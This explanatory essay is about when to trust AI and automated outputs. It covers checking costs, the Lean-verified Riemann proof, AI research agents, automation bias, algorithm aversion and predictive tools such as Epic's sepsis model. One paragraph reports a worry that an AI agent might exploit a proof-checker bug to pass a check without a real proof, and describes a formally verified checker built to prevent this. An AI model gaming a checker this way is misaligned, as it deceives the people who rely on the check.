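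Asking an automated system the same question twice does not show whether its answer is correct. A payroll program with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, and a language model may word a correct answer differently on each run.

Suppose an output has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong output costs L, and a reliable check costs c. Using the output unchecked costs p × L on average, so skipping the check makes sense only if

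p × L < c.

If a mistake in a contract would cost a firm $1,000 and having a clerk check for it costs $5, the firm should skip the check only when the error rate is below 0.5% (5 ÷ 1,000). At an error rate of 2%, skipping the check would save the firm $5 per contract but lose it an average of $20.

The firm also needs evidence that the error rate is that low. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 600 contracts from its ordinary work and find no mistakes to be 95% confident. Checking them would cost $3,000.

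Most real checks miss some mistakes. If the clerk catches only 60% of them, each check prevents an average loss of 0.6 × p × L, so checking is worth its cost only when the error rate is above about 0.83%. The other 40% still get through, and if the system makes many mistakes, the firm may do better not to use it.

A cheap, reliable check can make even a very unreliable system useful. Suppose a system fails nine times out of ten, each attempt costs $1, and checking each answer costs $5 and catches every error. If the attempts are independent, the user will need ten on average and pay $60 for a correct answer, much less than the $500 an expert might charge.

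### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 where a certain function equals zero, and the positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take 197 days.

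The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes the checks. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted it. They ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered.

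Outside mathematicians also ran their own checks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he repeated the checks on his university's servers in Waterloo with no errors, and he publishes the scripts so that others can repeat them.

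A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen no agent do so unasked. He built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

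Mathematicians can therefore be sure the hypothesis is true while still working out why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he calls a work in progress, is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its statement was short and already vetted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how a statement can go wrong. A natural way to write Fermat's last theorem in Lean, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

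In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could have wrongly concluded that it had checked the main theorem. In another recent project, a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

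### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can easily verify and its performance on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can mark the answers, so a model can practise on huge numbers of graded attempts. Feedback on the choice of a research direction, however, is slow and ambiguous. Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments applies to machines here much as it does to people.

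The argument is about whether an answer can be checked, not how hard it is to find. Mathematicians have failed for more than 160 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer could verify a proof of it.

The best evidence on open-ended work comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

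The agents' own reviewing tools had already found many of the same faults. Over dozens of revisions those tools never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second model, run on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

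Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and might also have favoured their own approach. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since outperformed. Kirgis and colleagues describe the results as early evidence and plan to repeat the test with those models.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models were still improving exponentially on some abilities, but when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

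*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their companies. Both are measured by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

AI is getting better at messy work too. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal figure grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. That widened the gap between the forecasts and real use, but it doesn't show a widening gap between two kinds of task. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests over several generations of models, and Kirgis and colleagues have published only their first round.

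Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. If he is right, people will find it easiest to trust AI with the work they can describe most exactly.

Ordinary software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a research paper, because tests cover only some of its behaviour. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming problems, about 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 29%, so many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong too.

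Code can also pass its tests and still be unfit to use. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged that none of the successful attempts was ready to merge as it stood. The usual problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. The agent used a model from early 2025, so its pass rate is out of date, but the tests still cannot detect those faults.

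Under the decision rule, a set of tests counts as a check that catches only some errors. It may catch even fewer if the same AI wrote both the code and the tests, because a model that misreads the task is likely to repeat the mistake in both.

### When only time can check

If no one can check a system's output in time, trust has to rest on its track record. That record should consist of forecasts that stated probabilities and came from the setting where people will use the system, since the schizophrenia models did much worse outside the trial they came from. The record also has to be long enough to test the probabilities. A few hundred forecasts are enough to check a stated risk of 20% or 30%, such as a chance of rain.

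If a risk is 0.5%, 400 patients would produce only about two cases. A hospital would need about 20,000 patients, or about 100 cases, to measure the rate to within a fifth either way. A share forecaster who is right 53% of the time would need a record of about 80 years to show any skill. It takes longer to find out whether a forecaster has skill when the outcome is less predictable.

People should therefore trust a chatbot less when they move from a coding question to one about a prognosis or a share price. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak and colleagues (2017) compared how much young adults, military personnel and older adults trusted technology in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. Trust did depend on the domain, in combination with the system's reliability, what it did and who was using it.

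Studies of chatbots suggest that users do not adjust their trust enough. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from an AI. Participants could not reliably tell them apart, trusted even the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors', and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how often language models are right, and that longer explanations made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. Neither study compared the same people's trust in an AI's code and in its prognoses, so we can't tell from them how much trust falls between the two.

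Users also cannot rely on a model's own estimates of its accuracy. Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their performance before and after tasks that ranged from predicting American football results to identifying sketches. The chatbots often failed to learn from their own performance. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14. The models that Chen, Green and colleagues asked about share returns were also overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow.

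### Relying on a system too much

*Automation bias* is the habit of deferring to an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats it as a form of inappropriate reliance. In 1995, soon after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda, an antenna cable came loose and the ship lost its satellite signal. The navigation system went on estimating the ship's position without allowing for wind and current. More than a day later the ship ran aground off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. A separate radio receiver on the bridge would have shown the error, but the officers did not compare its readings with the navigation system's.

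Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) reproduced the problem with students on a simplified flight task. Some students had an automated aid that prompted them to respond to events on their instruments, and others had only the instruments. The aid was right most of the time but gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of those six, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

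Automated advice can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of ratings right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

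This undermines the common plan of having a person approve a system's results, because a wrong suggestion made the radiologists much worse at checking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, though participants liked them less.

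### Relying on a system too little

People can also abandon a good system after watching it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran experiments on forecasting tasks, such as predicting business students' performance from their application data. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, some made forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's later forecasts or on a person's.

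Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their first experiment, about two-thirds of people who had not seen a forecasting model at work chose to rely on it rather than on human forecasts, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the people, whose errors were 15% to 29% larger in the experiments on students. Even participants who had seen the model beat the human forecaster tended to avoid it.

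The effect should matter most where even the best forecast is often wrong. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, tests this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Participants were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the outcome was more unpredictable. Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation is that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before, so a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one feel further apart than a bad forecast and a worse one.

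Suppose an algorithm is always off by 4 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and off by 9 points the other half. The person's average error is 4.5, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if people's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, their dissatisfaction with the algorithm is always √4 = 2, while their dissatisfaction with the person averages (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5. They therefore prefer the person, who is sometimes perfect. This preference does no harm in payroll, where an algorithm can be perfect too. In markets or psychiatry, where no method can be perfect, it leads people to gamble on a less accurate method.

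People may also judge an algorithm against their performance goal, when the useful comparison is with their own accuracy. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst worked, participants in one study kept to their own forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their goal.

People are more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust a model's forecasts of students' test percentiles. About 70% of those who could change the forecasts chose to use the model, compared with slightly under half of those who could not. Allowing changes of up to 2 percentile points worked about as well as allowing up to 10, and small limits preserve most of the model's accuracy.

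### Decisions about individuals

The stakes are higher when an institution uses a forecast to decide what happens to a person. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about them based on that prediction. They examine eight prominent uses, including tools for pretrial release, child welfare investigations and hiring, and argue that such systems tend to fail even by their own standard of accuracy.

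Some objections to automated prediction concern its accuracy. Life outcomes are hard to predict, and the people a tool is used on often differ from those in its training data. Other objections would remain even if the forecast were accurate. A court that detains everyone likely to miss a hearing may never consider whether a text-message reminder would have brought them in. The tool may also predict a poor substitute for the outcome that matters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an American tool for finding patients who needed extra care predicted their medical costs instead of their illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the tool underestimated their needs. Choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those offered help from 18% to 47%.

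Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such a tool before anyone uses it. A model built by Epic, a medical-records software company, shows why this matters. The model was designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

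At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with about 7% of all stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It flagged only 183 stays with sepsis in which doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

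One explanation for the gap is that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the staff already knew. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the scores it gave before clinicians ordered a blood test for infection were little better than chance. In 2022, Epic released a revised version that hospitals train on their own patients.

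Nobody can check a sepsis warning for a particular patient before acting on it. But hospitals could have measured the model's error rate in their own wards by running it on their past records before switching it on, as Wong and colleagues did afterwards.

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that institutions will still have to make decisions, and people may make them worse than algorithms do. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, argue that algorithms generally outperform people and that aversion to them has serious consequences for law and policy. Paul Meehl's comparisons of clinicians and formulas also favor formulas. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail decisions in New York City and estimated that it could cut crime by released defendants by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without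 increasing crime.

Those figures come from simulations. Researchers can see how released defendants behaved, but Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) had more direct evidence, from a place where judges see an algorithm's recommendation. They found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges were using information that the algorithm lacked.

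These results answer the objection that people predict better than algorithms, but not the objection that prediction is the wrong basis for the decision. For example, a court with a more accurate forecast of who will miss a hearing still doesn't know whom a reminder would help.

A prediction is easier to justify when it leads staff to look at a patient sooner, because a doctor can check the warning at the bedside. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different sepsis tool at five hospitals. Among patients it flagged before they had received antibiotics, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The study was not randomised, and clinicians who answer alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways.
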